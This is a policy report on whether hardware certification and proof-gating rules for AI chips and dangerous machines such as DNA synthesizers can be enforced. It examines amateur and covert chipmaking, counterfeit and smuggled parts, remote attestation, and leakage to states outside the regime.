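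The comparison is also unfair to the 28 nm process because most of the gap in memory speed comes from the cheap memory that Google used. A new design could pair 28 nm processors with much faster memory. Controls on high-bandwidth memory are therefore more important than they might seem, because they limit AI chips made with old processes as well as new ones.

The chokepoint can't stop anyone from running small models, however. At one byte per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters takes up 8 GB. A chip that reads 34 GB a second could read the whole model about four times a second and produce one word fragment each time, which is roughly the speed of speech. That would be enough to plan, write messages or send commands to a machine.

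### Where to put the gate instead

Controls on advanced chipmaking are therefore best suited to the large clusters that companies use to train and run frontier AI. The controls depend on a technical lead that they encourage China to close, so they may work for years rather than decades. They also do nothing about chips already sold.

For machines that act on the world, regulators would do better to look for concentration among the makers of the finished product. Dozens of companies make DNA synthesizers, which is few enough to inspect, and each knows what its machine does and could write a suitable rule for it. The chip inside could come from any certified supplier. This works less well for home-built drones, because the sellers of motors, batteries and microcontrollers have no reason to think their parts will be used in a weapon.

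## Could chips be made secretly or on a small scale?

Amateurs have made working chips at home, but the best documented have about a hundred transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work. An AI accelerator has tens of billions, and nobody is close to making one at home. But a government might make accelerators in a hidden factory. The much simpler chips that control valves and motors are so cheap and common that an attacker wouldn't need to make them.

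Tegmark and Omohundro list "rogue GPU creation" among the things that formally specified physical security should prevent. To prevent it, a regime would have to control chipmaking machines as well as chips.

### Chips from garages and university laboratories

Sam Zeloof made his first integrated circuit, an amplifier with six transistors, in his garage in 2018 while in high school. His next design, the Z2 of 2021, had 100 transistors. downes.ca's *Homemade 1000+ transistor array chip*, a copy of Zeloof's own account, compares this with the 2,200 in Intel's first processor, the 4004. The "1000+" in the title refers to the 1,200 transistors on one piece of silicon that held several chips. The Z2's smallest important features were 10 micrometres (10,000 nm) across.

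Zeloof had made 15 of these chips. At least one worked completely, and in at least two others about 80 percent of the transistors worked. Hackaday's *The Zeloof Z2 Intergrated Circuit Has 100 Transistors* (2021) notes that he hadn't measured every sample and had no proper yield data yet.

A rough calculation shows why yield makes larger chips so hard to produce. If each transistor works with probability *p*, independently of the others, a chip with *n* transistors works with probability *pⁿ*. Zeloof's yield of one good chip in 15, at 100 transistors each, implies that *p* is about 97.3 percent. At that rate, a chip with 2,200 transistors would have less than a one in 10²⁵ chance of working. For half of all 50,000-transistor chips to work, only about one transistor in 72,000 could fail, a failure rate nearly 2,000 times lower than Zeloof's.

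The formula is too pessimistic, because untested chips may have been good and defects tend to cluster. If failures were independent, a chip with only 80 working transistors would be extremely unlikely. Even so, clustering doesn't close a gap this large.

Students at Hacker Fab, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, build chipmaking tools and publish the designs to make this kind of work easier to copy. Bourcart and Hakim (2023), in *Hacker Fab*, put the cost of the whole laboratory at $70,000. It had 12 people, occupied 600 square feet and used 4.5 kW of power, about as much as an electric water heater. Making one device took about ten hours, including four hours of active work.

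The main tool is a stepper, which projects a circuit pattern onto one small area of silicon after another. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) describes one that costs about $3,000 and resolves details of 2 µm. The cheapest commercial machine in the paper's comparison resolves 1 µm and costs at least $100,000. The Carnegie Mellon laboratory that built the stepper has used it to make hundreds of devices, including transistors with a gate length of 5 µm, and groups at two other universities have built copies. However, these are individual transistors, and Gonzalez and colleagues don't report a working processor or the yield of a complete circuit.

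Other amateurs have tried making memory. In 2026 a YouTuber who calls himself Dr. Semiconductor made a small array of memory cells in a garden shed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enthusiast builds his own RAM in garden shed cleanroom*. The cells could store a charge, but they needed refreshing about every 2 milliseconds, according to SlashGear's *This YouTuber Made Computer RAM At Home*, whereas ordinary memory can go about 64 milliseconds between refreshes.

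A university with professional equipment can go much further. Researchers at Penn State built a simple computer from materials a few atoms thick instead of silicon, and The Express Tribune reports that they made more than 1,000 of each of the two transistor types it needed. So a well-equipped laboratory can probably make basic controllers today, though only a few at a time.

### How many transistors does a dangerous machine need?

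Many physical actions need very little computing. The counts below for the ATmega328P and the RP2350, two microcontrollers popular with hobbyists, are minimums calculated from their memory sizes.

| Chip | Transistors | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Zeloof's Z2 | 100 | Testing the manufacturing process |
| Intel 4004 (1971) | About 2,200 | Desk calculators |
| Texas Instruments TMS1000 (1974) | About 8,000 | Toys and household appliances |
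| Intel 8051 (1980) | About 50,000 | Industrial controls |
| ATmega328P | At least 360,000 | Early hobby drones |
| RP2350 | At least 25 million | Precise control of several motors |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | Training and running large AI models |

A few thousand transistors are enough to open valves in a fixed order, start a pump or trip a circuit breaker. That covers much of what the controller in a DNA synthesizer or a waterworks does. Keeping a small drone level takes more, but hobbyists have done it with 8-bit microcontrollers. A chip needs a large number of transistors only if it has to run a capable AI model itself, not if it takes commands from an AI in a data centre.

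Small workshops can't make accelerators, and low yield is only one of the reasons. If each transistor made with the Hacker Fab stepper, including its wiring, took up a square 50 µm on a side, the transistors in an H100 would cover 200 square metres. The stepper exposes an area of 1.04 by 0.58 mm at a time, and each exposure takes 8 seconds. At that rate, patterning just one of the dozens of layers in a modern processor would take 84 years.

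On the same assumption, an 8,000-transistor controller would cover only 20 square millimetres and fit easily on the stepper's largest sample. Better yields could therefore make homemade controllers feasible long before homemade accelerators, if anyone had a reason to want them.

### Buying parts instead of making them

An attacker has little reason to want homemade chips while shops sell better ones. The Hacker Fab stepper, a chipmaking tool, for example, runs its motors with a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a board that costs about $5 and carries an RP2350 chip. Gonzalez and colleagues say that any sufficiently powerful microcontroller should work. The RP2350 is hundreds of thousands of times more complex than Zeloof's homemade Z2.

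A mandate might eventually end sales of uncertified microcontrollers, but many would remain in circulation. With 30 billion entering use each year and a mean life of five to fifteen years, between 150 and 450 billion are in use. Someone who needed a thousand could pull them out of discarded appliances.

Even without a microcontroller, an attacker could wire together individual transistors, which would still be on open sale. Hobbyists have rebuilt 1970s processors this way. At three cents each, 8,000 transistors cost $240. The result would be bulky and slow, but fast enough to control a machine that opens valves in order.

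Someone who wants a custom chip can also order one. In a shared production run, many customers put small designs on the same wafer and split the cost. Google sponsored runs that made 360 designs, chosen from more than 600 submissions from 19 countries. Another service, Tiny Tapeout, lists a 4-bit and a 16-bit processor in one of its runs. Bourcart and Hakim gave its price in 2023 as $100. According to FOSSi Foundation's *El Correo Libre Issue 97* (2026), a newer service called wafer.space, which aims to serve "all comers", opened its first run in February and was delivering chips by May.

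A certification rule could cover these services fairly easily, because the organiser and the foundry both receive the design before anyone makes the chip and could refuse any processor without a proof checker. But a customer they turned away could still buy the $5 board.

The owner can swap a certified controller chip for another, just as they can a gateway on the cable. The check has to be part of something harder to replace, such as a sealed assembly that contains both the checker and the parts that build the DNA. Certification would then cost more than the 10 cents per microcontroller assumed earlier.

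### Small commercial factories

Several companies want to sell chip factories that are much smaller and cheaper than today's. Their claims are well ahead of the public evidence.

Zeloof co-founded one of them, Atomic Semi, in 2022 with Jim Keller, a well-known chip designer. It changed its name to Fab2 in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* reports that the company plans to mass-produce small chip factories and designs all their tools itself, from pumps to lithography machines. The factories are supposed to produce prototypes within hours. 聯合新聞網's *與台積電模式互別苗頭？*, a Taiwanese news report, also says that Zeloof reached about 300 nm in his garage. That is more than 30 times finer than the Z2, but still about ten times coarser than a 28 nm process.

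There is reason to doubt Fab2's account of its premises. The company says it has 120,000 square feet in Austin, Texas, and a 30,000-square-foot manufacturing site in nearby Lockhart. But 商傳媒's *前科技高管晶片新創遷總部 奧斯汀成美半導體新據點* (2026), drawing on reporting by the Austin American-Statesman, says state filings show a $3.9 million warehouse conversion in two phases, of about 6,000 and 7,555 square feet. Austin's economic development office did not know of the 120,000-square-foot site, and its counterpart in Lockhart said Fab2 had no plant there and had never contacted it.

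InchFab, founded by MIT graduates, sells equipment for making chips on wafers smaller than the industry standard. In 2020 it said that a full set of tools for 2-inch wafers would cost less than $1 million. It intended the tools first for tiny mechanical devices such as sensors, and only eventually for advanced chips. More recently it has quoted $5 million to $15 million for systems the size of a shipping container, according to TechRadar's *Just imagine what could get done*. A conventional plant costs billions, so this is still a tiny fraction of the price, but the price doesn't indicate how many working chips a system can produce.

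Japan's Minimal Fab is older and better established. It uses half-inch wafers in machines about 30 cm wide, which keep the silicon sealed so the building doesn't need a clean room. Google's account of open chip design mentions that Minimal Fab has released a design kit, the set of rules and models that outside engineers need to design for a process. The release suggests that the process is reasonably settled, but it doesn't establish the yield.

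Substrate, an American start-up, aims to make the most advanced chips. In October 2025 it announced a lithography machine that uses X-rays from a particle accelerator, and said it had printed features of about 12 nm. The company reported these results itself, and they were for test patterns rather than working chips. Substrate plans to build large factories, so even if it succeeds, it would add a supplier of advanced chips but not a way to make AI accelerators on a small scale.

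If small factories become common, they could weaken control over foundries, because a regulator would have hundreds of sites to watch instead of a few dozen. But a company that builds every tool in its factories is also a convenient place to put a gate. A maskless lithography tool receives its pattern as a digital file, much as a DNA synthesizer receives a sequence, so its maker could require a signature on each design. This wouldn't work for the Hacker Fab stepper, because anyone can download its software and delete the check.

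### A state's hidden factory

A government could afford real accelerator production and might manage to keep it secret. China is the case with the most public evidence.

In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that Huawei was assembling a secret network of chip factories, according to Bloomberg. The association said Huawei had bought at least two plants and was building at least three more under other companies' names, with an estimated $30 billion in state support. Plants under other names could buy American equipment that Huawei couldn't. In 2025 the Financial Times used satellite images to describe three new plants in Shenzhen's Guanlan district and linked them to Huawei. Huawei has denied links to the companies that run two of them.

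In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV lithography machine with help from former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. The prototype was finished in early 2025 and nearly filled a factory floor. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

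These reports show that secrecy on this scale is hard to maintain, but they are a biased sample, since nobody can report on a factory that stayed hidden. They also came late, as the prototype had existed for months before the public heard of it. In 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a bitcoin-mining machine already on sale and discovered that the Chinese foundry SMIC could make 7 nm-class chips. A hidden factory that supplied only hidden data centres would give analysts no product to take apart.

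A covert factory could also be small by industry standards. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on a standard wafer. If 40 percent of them worked, as in the industry estimate for Chinese factories without EUV, each wafer would yield 24 usable chips. Making 100,000 accelerators would then take about 4,200 wafers. A large plant processes perhaps 50,000 wafers a month, but a plant that processed only 1,000 a month could make that many in just over four months.

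A state making processors secretly would also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes from a different kind of factory. Each H100 uses five stacks of it, so 100,000 H100s would need half a million stacks. A state without its own supply would have to hide a second plant or obtain the memory abroad.

### How could outsiders find a hidden factory?

A chip factory needs power, very pure water, special gases, hundreds of precise machines and skilled people, and each of these leaves traces. The estimates below assume that each wafer takes about 8 tonnes of water and 2 MWh of electricity, roughly the figure implied by TSMC's published totals for 2023. The last column is a judgement based on those numbers and on the Chinese cases.

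| Sign | 50,000 wafers a month | 1,000 wafers a month | How useful for finding the smaller plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 140 MW | About 3 MW, or somewhat more | Weak, since many ordinary factories use as much |
| Water | About 14,000 tonnes a day | About 280 tonnes a day | Weak |
| Gases and chemicals | Constant deliveries from specialist suppliers | Smaller deliveries | Moderate, unless the state makes its own |
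| Tool purchases | Hundreds of machines | Dozens | Strong for imports, weak for domestic tools |
| Staff | Thousands | Hundreds, many with rare skills | Fairly strong, because people talk and change jobs |

Tool purchases are the most useful sign of new chip factories at present because so few companies sell the machines. The Shenzhen prototype matters partly because, if China can build its own lithography machines, outsiders will no longer be able to estimate from ASML's orders how many factories it is equipping.

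Researchers who study AI treaties look for several kinds of evidence. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten ways to verify an international AI agreement. A country could use five of them with little or no cooperation from the one it suspects: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They describe ways to evade each. Their list also includes inspections of chip factories, but these need the host country's consent and work mainly at sites that inspectors know about. Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control for lessons about AI, concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, verification would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed.

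The longer a secret plant exists, the more likely it is to be found. If outsiders had a 20 percent chance of finding it in any given year, it would have about a one in three chance of staying hidden for five years, which might be long enough to build it and run it for a couple of years. If they had a 50 percent chance each year, its chance of staying hidden that long would be about 3 percent. These rates are guesses, but the growing risk of discovery makes a secret factory more attractive to a state that needs one batch of chips than to one that needs a steady supply.

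A government could avoid building a new site by running extra wafers through a plant it has already declared. A thousand wafers in a plant that processes 50,000 are 2 percent of the total, and the owner could write them off as scrap. To catch this, inspectors would have to count wafers going in and chips coming out, and check what happened to the rejects.

Inspectors may have a better chance of finding the data centre that runs the accelerators than the factory that made them, unless the owner splits the chips among many smaller sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws 70 MW for the chips alone, more than 20 times the estimated draw of the small factory, and nearly all of that power turns into heat.

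## How do counterfeit and smuggled parts weaken a certification rule?

Counterfeiters would probably pass off some parts without a working proof checker as certified, and smugglers would get some certified parts to people who aren't allowed to have them. Cryptographic signatures can expose most of the fakes, but only if somebody outside the machine asks for a signature, and a synthesizer working on its own may never have to produce one.

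### Matching the proof to the machine

In his 2024 critique *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson imagines a DNA synthesizer that comes with a proof that it can't make harmful DNA. Even if the proof is correct, the buyer can't be sure that it describes the actual machine. The wiring might differ from the design, the factory might have made a mistake, or somebody might have added a back door. To rule these out, an inspector would need the full design and might have to take the machine apart into its smallest components. Dickson adds that giving inspectors this much access creates new security problems. He concludes that any guarantee about a physical system would need intensive, continuous inspection.

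A regime could inspect much less if it trusted the factory and could track each part from there to its owner. Criminals can disrupt that tracking in several ways, with different consequences.

| Fraud | What the buyer receives | Working checker? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeiting | A fake part with a forged certificate | None that anyone has verified |
| Re-marking | A genuine but uncertified part, relabelled as certified | No |
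| Diversion | A genuine certified part that the buyer isn't allowed to have | Yes |

Nearly all the evidence on fake chips comes from buyers who wanted real ones. Someone trying to get around proof-gating would gladly accept a chip without a checker, and would need the false label only to satisfy an inspector. The evidence therefore shows well how easily fakes move through a supply chain, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many a willing buyer could get.

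### Fake chips in American weapons

The largest public inquiry into counterfeit chips, by the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012), found about 1,800 cases of suspect parts in American military supplies, involving more than a million parts from over 650 suppliers. The cases came from 2009 and 2010, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012). The committee traced more than 100 of the cases back through the supply chain, and over 70 percent of the parts in them led to China. These figures don't show what share of all military parts were fake, which the committee didn't estimate.

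The supply chain was often long. Parts meant for Navy helicopters had changed hands five times before a subcontractor of the defence company Raytheon bought them, and neither Raytheon nor the Pentagon knew that they had come from a firm in Shenzhen. In another case, a Chinese supplier sent 18 memory chips for testing to a distributor for the defence company L-3 Communications. The samples passed, and the supplier then sold more than ten thousand chips that turned out to be counterfeit.

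The supplier had picked the samples, so their passing was almost no evidence about the rest of the chips. Even a random sample of 18 would have been weak evidence, because if 10 percent of the chips were fake, it would have had a 15 percent chance (0.9¹⁸) of containing none of them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried buying parts itself. As GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes, investigators invented a company and joined two online trading platforms, neither of which contacted the company's references. They then ordered 16 military-grade parts:

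- seven had real part numbers but were obsolete or rare
- five had real part numbers with dates after production had ended
- four had part numbers that didn't exist.

GAO received all 16 parts it ordered, and none was legitimate. An independent laboratory classed 12 as suspect counterfeits, and the other four could not have been genuine because GAO had made up their part numbers. GAO warned against generalising, because it had chosen hard-to-find parts and bought from the cheapest sellers. Even so, vendors made 40 offers to supply the four nonexistent parts.

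### What do tests catch?

GAO also published the laboratory's results for each test on the seven obsolete or rare parts. They are useful for a certification regime because they show how much detecting counterfeits depends on which tests an inspector runs. The table omits two solvent tests that the laboratory ran on only some of the parts.

| Test | Fakes that failed it |
|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 7 of 7 |
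| Opening the package to examine the chip inside | 6 of 7 |
| Electron microscope | 5 of 7 |
| Chemical composition of the metal | 4 of 7 |
| X-ray image | 2 of 7 |
| Size and shape | 1 of 7 |
| Whether solder sticks to the leads | 0 of 7 |

Visual inspection did best, but counterfeiters can improve a part's appearance more easily than its insides. Opening the package is harder to defeat, but it usually ruins the chip, so inspectors can open only a sample. On one part, solvent removed the surface and exposed traces of another manufacturer's name and a different part number. That looks like re-marking, the same fraud a certification regime would face if someone relabelled ordinary chips as certified.

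An electrical test, which checks whether a part works, may miss a counterfeit. ERAI is a company that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics industry. Its *2025 Annual Report*, by Akhoundov, found that 24 percent of the suspected counterfeits reported that year had passed electrical testing and 12 percent had failed. The rest had no electrical result reported, so two-thirds of those with a result had passed. The true share could be higher, because people often leave successful tests out of their reports. It could also be lower, because ERAI doesn't count a part as a suspected counterfeit if an electrical failure is the only evidence against it.

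A functional test of proof-gated hardware would have to include attempts to make the part break the rule. A controller with no checker would open valves and run pumps normally, so an inspector would notice the difference only by sending it a command without a valid proof and seeing whether it refused. Even that test might miss a fake designed to refuse the usual test commands and obey others.

ERAI's yearly counts of suspect or substandard parts don't show a clear trend. The count was 768 in 2022 and 786 in 2023, then rose to 1,055 in 2024, the most since 2015 (Akhoundov, *2024 Annual Report*), before falling to 748 in 2025. A single batch of 248 parts that the US government reported in May 2024 accounts for most of that fall. The counts also include only what people chose to report. Independent distributors and test laboratories sent in 80 percent of the 2025 reports, while chipmakers sent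 in about 4 percent.

Obsolete parts made up 60 percent of those reported in 2025. This is a problem for a regime that lets owners keep old equipment, because they will need spare parts that the original makers no longer sell. But more than a third of the reported parts were still in production, so buying current models wouldn't avoid counterfeits.

### A hardware check that counterfeiters defeated

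Cisco had already built some protection into its networking equipment, but Onur Aksoy still sold counterfeit versions, and in May 2024 a federal judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison. According to the Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024), he ran at least 19 companies and about 25 online storefronts, and imported tens of thousands of devices from China and Hong Kong. Many were older or cheaper Cisco models that counterfeiters had altered to look like new, expensive ones. Investigators found the counterfeits in hospitals, schools, and military systems that supported F-15 and F-22 fighters.

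Cisco's software checked that the hardware it ran on was genuine, but the counterfeiters often added components that bypassed the check. They could do this because the check ran entirely inside a device in their workshop. A proof checker that only examines its own machine would have the same weakness, although the tamper protection that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would make it much harder to bypass.

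### Smuggled AI chips

Smuggling doesn't alter the part, so a smuggled GPU with a working checker would reject the same programs in Shenzhen as in Texas. This makes smuggling less damaging to a proof-gating rule than to an export ban. But the new owner could attack the tamper protection in private for as long as he liked. The same routes could also carry uncertified chips, including those from states outside the regime, to buyers within it.

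Those routes appear to be large. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. These figures come from a model that extrapolates from known cases, not from a count of confirmed shipments. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Taken at face value, those listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

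*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a later estimate that covers smuggling through the end of 2025. Its median is computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two models, one based on evidence of chips leaving legal channels and the other on evidence of chips on sale in China. For 2024 alone, it estimates 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure. This agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would provide, because Epoch AI's resale model borrows from Grunewald and Fist's.

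The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but few have been proven in court. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have noticed between 10 and 80 percent of the chips that left legal channels. It based its central guess of 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion.

Records can show that chips are missing without showing where they went. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, are unexplained, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

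### The dummy servers

Prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases since 2025. A November 2025 indictment concerned chips allegedly sent to China through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In a much larger case in March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other men with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs to China (Fortune, 2026). Police arrested two of the men and the third was still a fugitive, but prosecutors did not accuse the company.

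According to the indictment, the men sent the servers through a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the real customer. Auditors might want to see the servers there, so the men allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of replicas, Fortune reported in April. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes security footage, cited in the indictment, of one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them to the replicas. The Department of Justice describes this as staging "bogus equipment to pass audit inventories".

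None of this has been proven, but it shows how fakes and diversion can work together. While the real servers were somewhere else, even dummies that computed nothing could take their place in the warehouse if they had the right stickers. The same trick could fool an inspector who verified certified hardware by reading labels.

### A signature instead of a label

The best reply to the sticker problem is remote attestation, in which a device sends a signed statement of what it is and which software it is running. During manufacture, each certified chip gets a secret key that never leaves it, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. To check a device, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip signs that number together with a hash of its software, and the verifier checks the signature against the certificate. The random number is different for each check, so a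 recorded response can't be reused.

A copied label wouldn't pass a signature check, since a label contains no key. If the auditors in the Supermicro case had required a signature from every server, a dummy could not have produced one. Software could also repeat the check on every connected chip each day, which officers could not do in person. Grunewald and Fist found that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, too few to visit every data centre there each month.

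Attestation answers part of Dickson's question. A valid signature shows that a certified chip is present and running the approved software, assuming nobody has extracted its key or bribed someone at the factory to certify a false one. It doesn't show that the chip controls the pumps and valves. A dummy could also pass the random number to a genuine chip in another country and return that chip's answer.

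A time limit can make this harder, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a signal goes from a server in Kuala Lumpur to a chip and back within 5 ms, the chip is at most 750 km away, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer is inconclusive, since the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. Grunewald and Fist propose a similar policy. Chip designers would add software that lets owners prove their chips aren't in China, and the US could make regular proof a condition of export.

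### Who asks for the signature?

All of this depends on someone requesting a signature from the chip and being able to act if it doesn't produce one. For AI chips in a data centre, a cloud customer can require a signature before sending data, an AI company can require one before releasing a model to the server, and the chipmaker can require one before supplying updates. A chip that couldn't produce a signature would lose much of its commercial value.

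A stand-alone synthesizer has no such partner. Its owner types in a sequence and the machine makes the DNA without involving an outside computer, so nothing checks whether the machine is genuine. The people its product might harm would want a signature, but they don't know the machine exists.

A regulator could ask the companies that sell a synthesizer's chemicals to demand a fresh signature from the machine with each order. This would catch an honest laboratory that had bought a fake by mistake, and would at least inconvenience someone who had bought one on purpose. That person could still buy chemicals from a reseller, or order them with a genuine machine and use them in the fake. The regulator could also have machines made to need a new signed licence every month, but whoever builds a fake can leave that requirement out.

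Location checks have the same limit. If a smuggled chip stops responding, the authorities learn that something is wrong, and perhaps which exporter to investigate, but the chip keeps working unless it is designed to shut down.

American legislators have moved towards location checks without settling how strong they should be. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve the Chip Security Act, one of the three bills due to be attached to the annual defence bill. Asianet Newsable reported that the act mandates location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that existing security practices can count towards compliance. Both reports could be right if the act requires companies to verify where chips go but lets them choose how.

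The bill's prospects improved during the autumn. The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that by November the Senate's version of the defence bill included it, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland later reported that the three bills had changed little in the final negotiations and that Congress had passed the defence bill every year for half a century. ZDNet Korea says that even if it passes, the Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules on reporting unauthorised chip movements.

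### How many fakes would get through?

Where nobody can demand a signature, a regime has to rely on inspection. Suppose a million parts arrive, 1 percent of them are fake, and tests catch 95 percent of the fakes. The number that pass is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 500.

This is a good result for honest buyers. Only about one accepted part in 2,000 would be fake, so a laboratory that bought ten would have a 0.5 percent chance of getting any fakes. A malicious buyer could get ten fakes without buying the roughly 20,000 parts that random picking would require, because the person selling the fakes knows which ones they are. The 500 fakes would be fifty times as many as he needs.

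Even very accurate tests can let many fakes through. Catching 99 percent of 10,000 fakes would still miss 100, and reducing that to ten would require catching 99.9 percent. Two independent tests that each caught 95 percent would together miss 25. Real tests aren't independent, though, because fakes from one workshop tend to share the same strengths and flaws, so a test that misses one may miss the whole batch.

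What inspectors do after a test catches a fake may matter more. If they only confiscate it, and 5% of fakes pass, a buyer who wants ten can expect to get them by submitting about 200. If the first fake caught leads to an investigation that stops him, his first ten must all pass. If the tests are independent, the chance of that is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

Finding counterfeit parts has often led to little effective follow-up. American customs officers seized about 180 shipments to Aksoy's companies between 2014 and 2022, but he often kept ordering from the same suppliers afterwards. Cisco sent him seven letters telling him to stop, and his lawyer, at his direction, answered at least two of them with forged documents. The Senate committee found that most of its 1,800 cases had apparently never reached the Pentagon or the police. A certification regime could do better by making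 companies report every fake and tracing each one to its seller, which costs much less than opening a million chips.

Whether ten fakes are too many depends on what they control. Ten uncertified GPUs are far too few to train a frontier model but could run a fairly large open one. For a synthesizer, even one fake controller could be too many. Inspectors could test every synthesizer, since there are only thousands, but at the same rates, testing 5,000 would still leave two or three fakes in use.

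## What happens if some states do not take part?

If some states refuse to join, ungated machines will stay on sale and some of the activity that members forbid will move abroad. Members could still keep most uncertified drones and chips out of their own markets. They would have far less protection against a virus made in a country without such a rule, because customs checks would not stop it from spreading across borders.

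### Making, hosting and causing harm

A state outside the regime can weaken it by making ungated devices. China has about a third of the world's capacity for older kinds of chip, so its refusal alone would leave plenty of ungated controllers on the market. Members could ban imports of these chips and products containing them, but smugglers would get some through.

A non-member state can also host activity that members forbid. Someone in a member country could rent an uncertified GPU in a data centre there, and only data would cross the border. Customs checks wouldn't catch this, so members would have to act against the person renting the GPU or the companies that supply and connect the data centre.

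Somebody can use an ungated machine in a non-member state to do harm that spreads across borders. If a terrorist group makes a virus this way, people in member states may die even though every machine in their own countries complied with the rules. Their proof checkers won't help, but their governments can watch for outbreaks, develop vaccines and put pressure on the state concerned.

US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American AI chips, but the companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to prevent this, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that four days later President Trump said he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad at all. Such a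 ban would limit American companies, but companies from other countries could build the data centres instead.

### Measuring the leak

Jurisdictional leakage is the movement of restricted activity to places where the rule doesn't apply. Economists who study climate policy measure it with a ratio that also works here:

leakage rate = rise in ungated activity abroad ÷ fall in ungated activity at home.

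Suppose laboratories in member states make 10,000 batches of DNA a year on ungated synthesizers, and a mandate reduces this to 2,000. The number made on ungated machines in non-member states rises from 5,000 to 7,000 because some customers take their orders there. The leakage rate is 2,000 ÷ 8,000, or 25 percent. The world total falls by 6,000 instead of 8,000.

A low overall leakage rate may hide the cases that matter. Suppose ten of the 8,000 lost batches were for people who wanted to make something dangerous, and nine of those people went abroad. Their leakage rate would be 90 percent. Most honest customers have no reason to move, since a gated synthesizer can make what they need, so the overall rate can be low even if the mandate stops few malicious customers.

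### The nuclear treaty and the Khan network

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known attempt to control a dangerous technology without every state's agreement. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire the weapons, and in return they get help with civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is probably a large part of the reason, though American promises of protection also persuaded some allies not to acquire them.

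In 2025 five members of the United Nations were outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan. All except South Sudan have nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed it. This is mostly because governments that wanted the bomb had a good reason not to be bound by the treaty. States that refused proof-gating would likewise probably include those that most wanted ungated machines.

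Pakistan's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty affected countries that had joined. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, where he worked for a nuclear industry contractor. He used them in Pakistan's weapons programme, and later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Malaysian factory made many of the parts for Libya, and the network shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying some of these parts, and Libya gave up its programme two months later.

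The network run by A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, sold Libya centrifuge parts that were made in Malaysia and shipped through the United Arab Emirates. Those three countries belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Pakistan did not. A proof-gating regime that monitored only non-members would miss a similar network, in which an outsider supplies the knowledge and companies in member states make and ship the goods.

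The comparison is too hopeful in that enrichment technology is harder to put to use. Even with Khan's help, Libya never built a working enrichment plant, because it would have needed thousands of precise machines and people who could run them. A synthesizer arrives ready to use, and an AI model is even easier to pass on.

### Flags of convenience

In shipping, member states have long regulated outsiders who need access to their territory. A ship follows the safety law of the country where its owner registers it, and owners can choose a country they have no other connection with. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity. They earn fees from this, much as a small state might earn money by hosting data centres that other countries forbid.

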